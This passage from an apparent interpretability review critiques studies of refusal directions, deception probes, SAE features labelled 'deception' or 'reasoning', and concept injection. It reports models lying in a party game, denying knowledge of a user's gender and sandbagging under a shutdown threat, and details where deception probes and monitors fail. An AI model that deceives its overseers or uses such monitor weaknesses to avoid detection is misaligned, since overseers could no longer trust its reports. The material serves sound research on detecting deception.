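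Itai and colleagues found far lower cosines than Son and colleagues: 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. This is likely partly because Son and colleagues kept only prompts that the models refused. Itai and colleagues included questions that the model answered anyway, so their directions may reflect what makes a question unanswerable more than refusal itself. They also took these directions from slightly different layers. Both studies found a shared component, but its size is uncertain.

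Itai and colleagues also rebuilt their directions from unmatched datasets, which for harm were the kind Arditi and colleagues had used. At the same length, these directions had consistently smaller effects than those built from matched datasets. This suggests that part of an ordinary refusal direction encodes differences between the datasets and does little to cause refusals.

### What random directions rule out

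Three studies published in November 2026 tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The largest is Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, which mainly concerns transferring directions from one model to another. The figures below are for added vectors:

| Study and model | Test | Tested direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
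| Armstrong and colleagues, ten models | 64 harmless prompts, five repetitions | 50% to 100% refused, depending on the model | At most 1% of that effect |
| Kazei, Qwen3-1.7B | 30 questions | 30% refused | At most 13% refused |
| Kazei, Gemma 2 2B | 30 questions | 30% refused | 3% to 7% refused |
| Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 128 pairs of each kind | Clear changes in the middle layers | No systematic change, in a single run |

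Armstrong and colleagues' result is the most convincing. The models' own refusal directions made them refuse about 79% of harmless prompts on average, so 1% of that effect is less than one extra refusal in 64 prompts. The researchers also took random directions from one model and transferred them to another using a map fitted to real activations. The transferred directions should resemble the ones a model uses more closely than purely random directions do, but they had no more effect than the purely random ones.

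Kazei's samples are much smaller. In Qwen, the difference between nine refusals out of 30 and four could easily be chance. The difference in how replies opened is too large for that, since 29 began like refusals with the tested direction and at most 12 did with any control, including one made from shuffled labels. Kazei also found that a vector's length alone can matter. One random vector, at 1.2 times the length of the activation, changed the outcome on 16 of 30 questions.

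At moderate strengths, general disturbance doesn't explain why these directions cause refusals. But the controls can't show that the directions represent refusal rather than a broader concept. A direction for danger, doubt or general caution could also cause more refusals than random directions do.

Comparing the directions for different kinds of refusal is more useful here because each direction has its own meaning. These comparisons suggest that the refusal direction reflects a wider reluctance to answer, along with some information about harm and wording, in proportions that depend on the prompts and the layer. But all these directions come from requests that models should decline or tend to decline by mistake, so the comparisons can't show how far the reluctance extends.

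Researchers could test whether the refusal direction is specific to refusal by adding directions for alarm, doubt or bad news, built from text that contains no requests, and counting refusals. The experiment with the arousal direction described in the first section is close to this test, since that direction came from research on emotion and strongly affected refusal rates.

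## Do deception probes and features respond to deception?

Refusal is usually visible in a model's reply, but deception is harder to recognise because it depends on what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex.

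People can also deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a Mr Bronston. An examiner asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it hid that he had held accounts of his own.

Testing a deception probe requires a different honest control for each kind of text:

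| Kind of text | How it relates to lying | Honest control |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | False, and the model believes it to be false | A truthful answer to the same question from the same model |
| Misleading truth | Deceptive, but not false | A true answer that is just as evasive but misleads nobody |
| Role-play | Possibly false, but the user knows it is an act | The same character telling the truth |
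| Error | False, but the model believes it | Sincere mistakes on equally hard questions |
| Talk about deception | Describes deception without deceiving anyone | Accurate reports of fraud, honest confessions |

### Apollo Research's probes

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes the probes that most later work has tested. Each training example combines a simple factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from Llama-3.3-70B's activations which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so it uses the activations on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false.

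This contrast is well matched because the statement is the same under both instructions, and both tell the model to pretend. Topic and role-play in general should therefore largely cancel, leaving the difference between playing a deceptive person and playing an honest one. That difference could include an intention to mislead, but also a representation of an untrustworthy character.

The probes did well on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes' AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96. Apollo Research reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat exceeded.

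Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the second result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across replies. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

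Ordinary chat is also an easy control, because replies to everyday instructions differ from the deceptive replies in topic, tone and the presence of any reason to lie. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on ordinary chat, 2 on honest replies in a scenario that tempts the model to lie, and 4 on deceptive replies in the same scenario, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary chat and catches 95% of the deceptive replies. It also flags 37% of the honest replies in that scenario, and a test on ordinary chat alone would miss these false positives.

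Apollo Research found signs of this problem. The probe responded far less to chat unrelated to deception, which the researchers took as evidence that it may partly detect text *related* to deception. It also responded to honest confessions of earlier deception, which belong in the last row of the table above.

Another of their probes, trained on role-playing scenarios, had the opposite weakness. It separated honest from deceptive replies well but did not separate deceptive replies from ordinary chat. Success in one comparison is therefore weak evidence of success in the other, and a deception probe needs to pass both.

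### Honest answers from someone with a reason to lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was only 0.374 on one dataset, in which the model plays a role that gives it a reason to deny known facts, so the probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies there.

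In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model tells the truth even though its role calls for a lie. They also found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

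To address this, they trained separate probes for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and forgery, by changing the two instructions. The best single probe, which they chose from a larger set of instructions using separate data, raised the mean AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they chose and scored the probes on the same data. But the choice wasn't arbitrary. When they split each dataset in two, the same probe was best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

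They also trained seven control probes on contrasts that don't involve deception, including jokes, privacy and role-play. The control probes' scores correlated with one another and formed a group separate from the deception probes' scores. This is some of the better evidence for selectivity, since it suggests that the deception probes all respond to something that jokes and role-play lack.

More varied training doesn't improve probes on every model. Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo-style probes on the targeted datasets and tested them on 31 models. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged) fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

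### Writing style and the identity of the model

A probe can also learn the style of its training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the text's style changed. Probes trained on several styles reached a mean AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. The earlier failures therefore came from narrow training data, and the activations did contain a signal that persists across styles.

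Kumar also tested whether the probes were measuring the model's uncertainty about the next token, which would be a nonspecific explanation of their scores. Removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so deception probes pass at least one test of the kind neuroscientists use to control for arousal. However, the probes still transferred poorly from one domain to another.

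A single direction captured only part of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* similarly reports that restricting Llama-3.1-8B's activations to a few of their main axes of variation let probes transfer to three new deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general representation of deception.

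A cruder confound arises when the honest and deceptive examples come from different models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The detectors worked much like probes but used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) instead of activations. They caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

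Lin and colleagues found the reason by giving the detectors only honest texts from two different models. The detectors still told the two models' texts apart accurately, so they had learned to identify which model wrote a text. Apollo Research's training pairs avoid this problem because they come from one model. The honest-against-honest test is still worth running, because it can expose any difference between two sources of text, including those nobody thought to control for.

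Errors confounded a second method, in which a trusted model rates how suspicious another model's work is. Wrong answers tended to be rated as more suspicious (a correlation of −0.66), so a monitor like this would flag a weak but honest model.

### Misleading answers that are true

Some researchers try to detect deception with truth probes, which learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. Berger tested whether such probes miss deception that involves no false statement. For each of 97 questions there was an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that was not false. One version of the probe learned from isolated statements and another from statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The percentages are the shares of answers that each probe classified as false:

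| Model | Training | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on isolated statements detected significantly fewer misleading truths than lies in all three models. The gap was smaller for probes trained on dialogues, and Berger suggests that these may detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

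Irrelevance could also explain the improvement. The misleading answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Unlike the honest answer, this doesn't answer the question. A probe trained on dialogues might respond to any reply that fits the question badly. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies, which is consistent with this explanation, but the probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements. Testing probes on true but irrelevant answers that mislead nobody would separate the two explanations.

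### Models whose beliefs researchers can check

Many experiments use models that researchers have trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted their outputs. If a model isn't lying, a low score from a deception probe is correct.

They therefore trained 13 new models, based on two versions of Qwen, that write out their reasoning before they answer. One group believes that the user is a woman. These models use feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly whether they know the user's gender, they reason that they do and then deny it. The honest controls are questions in the same format about things the models don't know, such as the user's age or hair colour. This holds the topic of hidden knowledge and the wording of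 a denial constant, which makes the comparison far stricter than one with ordinary chat.

Cooney and colleagues compared the results with those for models that had merely received instructions to lie. Besides the Apollo probe, they tested a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions:

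| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its accuracy was only 0.52 because its threshold, which again came from ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, which is still too low to conclude that a model is lying.

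The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed a Qwen model with no special training to conceal the user's gender, the Apollo probe's accuracy was still at chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. So the Apollo probe doesn't detect this kind of lie at all, while training the model to lie weakened the other probe.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

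Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole models to detect lies, using half the lie types in their collection. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. The detectors transferred between lie types that were similar on the surface. One trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

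In the chess example, the honest version describes the model as a strong player, while the other version includes a threat of permanent shutdown if it plays too well. A detector could therefore succeed by responding to the threat rather than to deception. Honest chess moves under the same threat would control for this, as the true report of a gas leak does in the first section's toy model.

Poor labels may also explain some of the failures, since even a perfect detector would score badly against labels that are often wrong. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review the labels, about a quarter of them changed.

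### Features labelled "deception"

SAE features labelled "deception" often get that label because they activate on texts *about* deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features also respond when a model deceives. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one team and can win by denying it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

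In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The inactive features lacked sensitivity, like the "watermelon" feature in the first section, but this doesn't show that they are nonspecific.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama-3.3-70B, using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. None of the adjustments stopped the model from lying about its team. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked. Turning down the deception features should have no effect if they were already inactive, as in Gemma. The evidence is preliminary, with only 2 to 30 games per model.

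They had more success separating responses to insider-trading prompts by overall patterns of feature activity. But the features that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, market regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They compared responses that made a trade with responses that refused, so those features may simply reflect the presence of trades in one group.

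Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes. They gave Qwen3-4B a random string, said it needed to stay hidden, and asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. But by the definitions above, a model that openly refuses to reveal the string isn't deceiving anyone. Most of the 112 features they identified have labels such as "secret", "hidden" or "negation", which describe the task better than "deception" does.

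Subtracting the ten most common of these features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Lim and colleagues tested significance by comparing the ten with 100 random sets of ten, but they drew those sets from the rest of the same 112 features. They had chosen all 112 partly because steering with them could flip the model's answers. The test therefore shows that the ten common features affect secrecy more than other features already known to affect it, but it can't show that secrecy features matter more than unrelated ones.

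Even that comparison is uneven, because the steering multiplied each feature's existing activation. Steering a feature that was inactive on a prompt therefore had no effect, and the ten features were by definition the ones most often active. The reported p-values below 0.001 are smaller than the method allows, since 100 control sets can't give an empirical p-value below 1/101.

Strengthening the ten features made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but reveal it in 50% of the cases where it had previously withheld it. Features that control secrecy shouldn't have both effects, but a general disturbance to the model could. Strengthening a control set of equally active features with unrelated labels would test for such a disturbance.

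### Steering with a deception direction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, provides a cleaner test with random directions. Llama-3.1-70B received scenarios that either told it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. For example, the model might compile a factory's safety log, knowing that an honest entry would lead to heavy fines. Luikham built difference-of-means directions for fabrication (making things up) and omission (leaving things out) from each kind of scenario. A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 100:

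| Scenario and steering | No steering | Direction from instructed deception | Direction from spontaneous deception | Range of six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only, add fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Incentive only, subtract fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Incentive only, add omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Incentive only, subtract omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
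| Told to fabricate, subtract fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |

Every deception direction falls outside the random range. With six random draws, the p-value can't be below 1/7, but most of the gaps are so wide that general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The exception is subtracting the fabrication direction where the model had only an incentive, because the model rarely fabricated there even before the subtraction.

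Luikham therefore looked separately at the scenarios in which the model fabricated without steering. Subtracting each of the two directions made 97% and 86% of these answers honest, respectively, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The 35% doesn't necessarily show that random directions promote honesty, because these scenarios were selected for a single fabricated answer, and some answers would probably have been honest on a second attempt even without steering.

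The comparison with random directions does not show what the deception directions represent. The ratings measure whether an answer contains falsehoods or leaves out facts, so a direction that made the model careless with facts could also score highly. The direction derived from instructed deception may act partly like an instruction to deceive, since the prompts used to derive it told the model to answer deceptively.

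Directions taken from the last token of the prompt steered best, but a probe trained on spontaneous deception at that position had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A direction that can cause deceptive answers therefore may not be useful for detecting whether the model is about to deceive.

### Do deception features suppress reports of experience?

One claim about AI consciousness depends on whether deception features are specific to deception. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama-3.3-70B to keep its focus on focus itself, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious. On each trial they steered with two to four features related to deception or role-play. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features,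 and in 16% of 50 when they amplified them.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's reports of experience were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of them, but it produced fewer. They write that, taken at face value, this suggests the model may be role-playing when it denies having experience, though they do not claim that it is conscious. Their argument works only if suppressing the features makes the model more honest, rather than changing its answers in some other way.

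In control tests, suppressing the deception features gave an average score of 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and amplifying them gave 0.20. Suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 categories. Changing the features did not produce reports of experience after other prompts, such as one about Roman history or one about consciousness as a concept. It also had little systematic effect on violent, sexual or other content that safety training discourages, so suppressing the features doesn't seem to remove the effects of that training in general.

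These controls address some explanations but leave others open. TruthfulQA measures accuracy, and a model that repeats a popular misconception may be sincerely mistaken. The gap between 0.44 and 0.20 could also arise because amplification makes answers worse, even if suppression makes them no more truthful than usual. The other prompts are less informative than they look, because a model that almost always denies experience after them may need stronger steering before any effect appears.

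Those controls change the prompt or the question but keep the same features. Testing whether the effect is specific to deception features also requires steering equally strongly with unrelated features that are just as active. If suppressing features for cooking or formal writing also produced reports of experience, the effect would not depend on the original features' connection with deception.

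The experiment measured how often the model answered yes to a yes-or-no question, so a tendency to say yes would produce the same result as honesty. Asking the model questions about itself whose honest answer is no, such as whether it has a body, would distinguish these explanations. If suppression also made the model claim to have a body, its claim to be conscious would be no more trustworthy than that one.

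The party-game experiments give a more direct reason for doubt. DeLeeuw and colleagues and Berg and colleagues both steered Llama-3.3-70B with a Goodfire feature labelled as tactical deception and misdirection methods. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned it down and up further than Berg and colleagues did, and the model still lied about its team in the game. They ran few games, and their prompts were very different, but if steering with the feature doesn't stop an outright lie, it gives little assurance that the model will answer a harder question honestly.

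Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to describe experience from the many people who do so in its training data, and may reproduce such descriptions without representing them as an act. If so, suppressing deception and role-play would leave the reports intact whether or not there was any experience behind them, so even perfectly specific features wouldn't rule this possibility out.

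## Do features labelled "reasoning" respond to reasoning?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and several groups have reported SAE features for behaviours in that reasoning. For example, Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* presents DeepSeek-R1 features for behaviours such as backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and trying another.

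Labels for reasoning features, like those for deception features, come from text. Researchers use either the passages that activate a feature most or a comparison of its activity on reasoning text and other text.

### Labels from top examples

Almost any direction can seem meaningful when researchers look only at its top examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT's last layer. They did the same for 33 random directions, and also drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was a random draw:

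| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Most activated a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2 |
| Furthest along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6 |
| Random draw | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 |

The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. One neuron's top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia were about historical events and those from novels were about people taking out documents or business cards. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

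Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, so finding a pattern among them is little evidence that the direction is special. SAE features are not BERT neurons, but partly random SAEs also score well on interpretability, as described earlier.

### Labels from a contrast

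Choosing features by contrast can pick up confounds, just as a difference of means can. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 1,000 solutions that earned a high reward during a model's training and 1,000 that earned a low one. Some of its features clearly separated the two groups. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward solutions, and the high-reward solutions were typically more than twice as long. A simple classifier that used only length, the boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was complete separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.70. The features may therefore reflect whether a solution is finished more than whether its reasoning is good.

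Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, put features chosen by contrast through a much harder series of tests. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature must meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
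- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

To find candidate features, the researchers took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from one of two reasoning datasets and 1,000 from a collection of general web text. One reasoning dataset contained worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the other contained answers to general questions with the thinking written out. The researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, ranked the features by Cohen's d between the two collections, and kept the top 100. In the main experiments, these candidates had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated reasoning text from web text fairly well.

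### Inserting a few words

If a feature represents reasoning, a few typical words should not be enough to activate it. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, and inserted some of them into 500 passages of web text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and kept the result of whichever method had the largest effect. They then calculated Cohen's d between the altered passages and untouched ones. These are the combined results for the main experiments, which covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset:

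| Class | Effect of the inserted words | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The paper reports that 45% to 90% of candidates were at least weakly token-driven across 22 configurations, but that range covers only the 14 main ones. The other eight, which add three models and two other ways of ranking features, widen the range to 43% to 96%. The effect was weaker in two Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of candidates were fully token-driven, compared with 23% to 66% in the main experiments.

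Keeping the best of eight results inflates these numbers very little. With 500 passages in each group, chance alone would raise the best d above 0.2 for fewer than 1% of features. More seriously, the comparison doesn't control for the insertion itself. Three stray tokens make any passage odd, so a feature that responds to odd text would count as token-driven. Inserting three tokens associated with a different feature would test for this.

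A token-driven feature may also respond to more than the tokens. Ma and colleagues report activation levels for one layer of Gemma-3-12B:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 417 | 26 |
| Web text with inserted words | 550 | 69 |
| Reasoning text | 558 | 144 |

The inserted words raised the mean almost to the level for reasoning text, but a few features with very large activations dominate the mean. The median rose only about a third of the way. Reasoning text must therefore contain something beyond the inserted words that activates a typical candidate, though this could be more words of the same kind.

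### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined the context-dependent features, up to 20 per configuration. For each feature, they gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the passages and tokens that activated it most, and asked the model to propose what the feature detects. The model then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. It had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round.

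Non-reasoning text counted against a feature only if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted only if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Even with these demanding thresholds, none of the 248 features in the main experiments or the 117 from the three additional models met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature activated on first-person plans for solving problems, including an arithmetic problem about stickers. It also activated strongly on a description of someone stocking a break room with coffee beans and tidying power cables, written with words such as "effectively", "first" and "thoroughly". But it did not activate on a paraphrase that solved the sticker problem without those words.

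Other counterexamples are weaker. One "non-reasoning" text explains that tourists must cross a jungle and then a river to reach a temple, which is arguably a plan. Another feature was active on a passage that works out 63 × 400 by multiplying by 4 and then by 100, but inactive on a paraphrase that says only that patterns such as powers of ten make multiplication simpler. If the paraphrase no longer contains the reasoning, a feature that detects reasoning should be inactive on it.

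### Why an SAE might prefer "wait" to reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect these results. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a × cue + b × varied content

The cue is one fixed direction that recurs in many reasoning texts, such as a direction for the word "wait". The varied content is everything that changes from one text to the next, and it spreads over many other directions.

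SAEs commonly keep the number of active features small by penalising activity. In the model, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.2. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared strength remains. If the varied content spreads over four directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.5, and about half of its squared strength remains. If it spreads over 100 directions, they are typically about 0.1, so most become zero and only about 1% remains.

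The SAE can therefore lose nearly all the varied content while keeping the cue, even though both started equally strong. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

The conclusion depends on the theoretical model's assumption that reasoning texts share only the cue, and that the rest of their content is random with no stable part. If they also shared a direction for backtracking, the SAE would, by the same mathematics, preserve that direction just as well. The theory explains why an SAE favours whatever recurs, but only experiments can show whether what recurs is a word or a process. The paper presents the theory as motivation for its experiments.

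### How far the negative result reaches

The definition is strict, and many useful features would probably fail it. The "watermelon" feature in the first section missed many texts about watermelons but could still be related to them. Ma and colleagues stopped searching once they had three counterexamples of each kind, so their results show that a feature can fail but not how often it fails on ordinary text. A positive control would help. If a feature that clearly detects French text failed the same search, a reasoning feature's failure would mean little.

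The selection of candidates may have excluded the most interesting features. Besides ranking highly, each candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.6. A feature that is never active on web text and is active in a share q of reasoning passages has an AUROC of 0.5 + q ÷ 2, so it must be active in at least a fifth of the reasoning passages to qualify. A feature that detected backtracking perfectly but was active in only 10% of them would score 0.55 and be excluded before the tests. Features for common phrases pass the threshold much more easily.

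Reasoning may also involve many features, none of which represents it alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule this out. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split one of a network's features into several, each of which might then respond to only some phrasings of the same argument. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features in a reasoning model, which consistently disrupted the formatting of its solutions. The paper concludes that written reasoning depends on coordinated features rather than a separate reasoning module. A fairer test of this possibility would measure how a combination of features responds to Ma and colleagues' paraphrases.

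Some evidence also suggests that single features can detect reasoning without its usual cue words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. They chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, then tested it on rewritten passages that kept the reasoning but dropped the cue words. The backtracking feature from their best SAE for this task detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the backtracking features from two ordinary SAEs detected under 5%.

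The comparison put the ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features. But that doesn't explain how the other SAE detected two-thirds of passages without cue words. Its feature may respond to setbacks, since people usually backtrack after something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues' controls don't test this, because they kept the cue words but discarded the original events. Passages in which a plan fails and nobody changes course would test it.

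### What steering adds

The best evidence against Ma and colleagues' conclusion comes from steering experiments in earlier papers on reasoning features. The researchers behind those papers do not seem to have published a reply. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues chose features that were active around words associated with reasoning. Strengthening these features raised benchmark scores by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. The features appeared only in models trained to reason. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it didn't. This raised the probability of the answer.

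Galichin and colleagues' results are also compatible with the features representing cue words such as "wait". A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could lengthen its reasoning, and longer reasoning often improves answers. Such a feature would also be more likely to appear in models that have learned to write "wait".

A feature for a cue word can still be useful. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) began with features that make keywords for a particular strategy more likely, then kept those that controlled the model's strategy best. Steering with them redirected models from wrong approaches to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. To test whether the features do more than produce keywords, researchers could insert the keywords directly and see whether accuracy improves as much.

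Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment is largely inconclusive. When they strengthened three features, one at a time, accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe the results as minimal changes or declines, but two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer.

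### When a feature is active and what it causes

A label that correctly describes when a feature is active may not describe what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, showed this with features related to how models talk about themselves. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or emotions, yet strengthening it reduced the share of answers containing a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model wrote about being deep in contemplation. However, only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so general damage may explain part of the change.

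A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B is a cleaner example. Subtracting it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label. It also raised the share of answers written mostly as "we" from 6% to 100%, which was unexpected from the label. About 89% of these answers remained free of heavy repetition. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, but most steering strong enough to change Qwen's style also damaged its text.

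Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested combinations of features, using a control that would suit claims about groups of reasoning features. They suppressed three Qwen features at once, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. In 7 of 72 outputs, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes. They then suppressed five other sets of three features, which were active on ordinary tasks, unrelated to the original topics, and matched to the original set in the size of the disturbance. None of the 360 outputs contained such codes.

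However, the unrelated sets broke 8% to 54% of outputs by a standard measure of broken text, compared with 4% for the original set. The original features therefore damaged outputs in an unusual way, but not more often. The test for meaningless codes also checked for patterns like those in the original set's outputs, so it could easily have missed equally distinctive damage from the other sets.

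## Can a model tell which concept was injected, or only that something was?

Most of the experiments so far interpret a component from outside the model. Concept injection instead uses the model's own reports. Researchers add a concept's direction to the model's activations, as in steering. They tell the model that they may have done so, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

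Accurate answers would suggest that the model can report on its own internal states, an ability called introspection. But a "yes", like activity in a brain region, could be a response to the particular concept or to any disturbance.

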